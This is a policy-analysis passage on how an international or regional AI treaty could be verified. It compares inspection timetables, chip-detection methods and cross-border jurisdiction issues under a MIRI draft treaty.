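Most of the regional body's delay comes from its timetable rather than its membership. If it allowed 5 days for explanations instead of 75, inspectors could enter on day 39, even with the assumed two weeks for a session and travel. A regional AI treaty could therefore set a much faster timetable.

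The comparison may still be too favourable to the regional body, because it assumes that someone notices on day 20 under either system. A site with 40,000 of these chips uses about 40 megawatts, so good satellite analysts have a fair chance of finding it. A regional secretariat with a handful of staff would depend on a member government for that analysis, or on a tip from the United States or China. Regional inspectors might, however, hear sooner from a local power company. The MIRI draft would also encourage insiders to speak up by banning retaliation against them and their families and offering them asylum.

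An inspector standing next to a computer in a data centre can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. The operator could also stop a training run within minutes of hearing that inspectors were coming, delete its records and use the chips to answer customers' questions. Uranium particles helped the IAEA to identify Iranian work from many years earlier, but a training run may leave no comparable trace in the building once the operator has copied the model elsewhere and wiped the machines.

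Inspectors would have a much easier task if the treaty banned undeclared chips as well as undeclared training runs. Under the MIRI draft, 40,000 chips in an undeclared building would be a violation whatever they had been used for, and an operator can't hide that many in a day. This rule would matter even more than fast inspections if the limit on training were as low as MIRI wants, because the same site could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours, before the draft's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors.

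The case is harder if the company, its engineers and its chips are in different countries. If an American company rented the 40,000 chips in Malaysia and controlled them from Singapore, an ASEAN inspectorate could enter the building, but the company's records and the finished model might both be in California. The MIRI draft makes each government responsible for the part of a restricted activity that takes place on its territory. A global agency could question all three governments at once, while ASEAN would have to ask the US government for help.

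Governments might not wait for a finding in any of these systems. The MIRI draft allows a member with credible evidence of a serious violation to act on its own, first with measures such as sanctions and ultimately with cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. The Council would review these actions afterwards. The draft sets deadlines of hours and days partly to encourage governments to wait for a ruling before using force. An accuser that believed the run was dangerous might wait from day 20 to day 49 for a decision, but it would be much less likely to wait until day 130, when the model would have been finished for 40 days.
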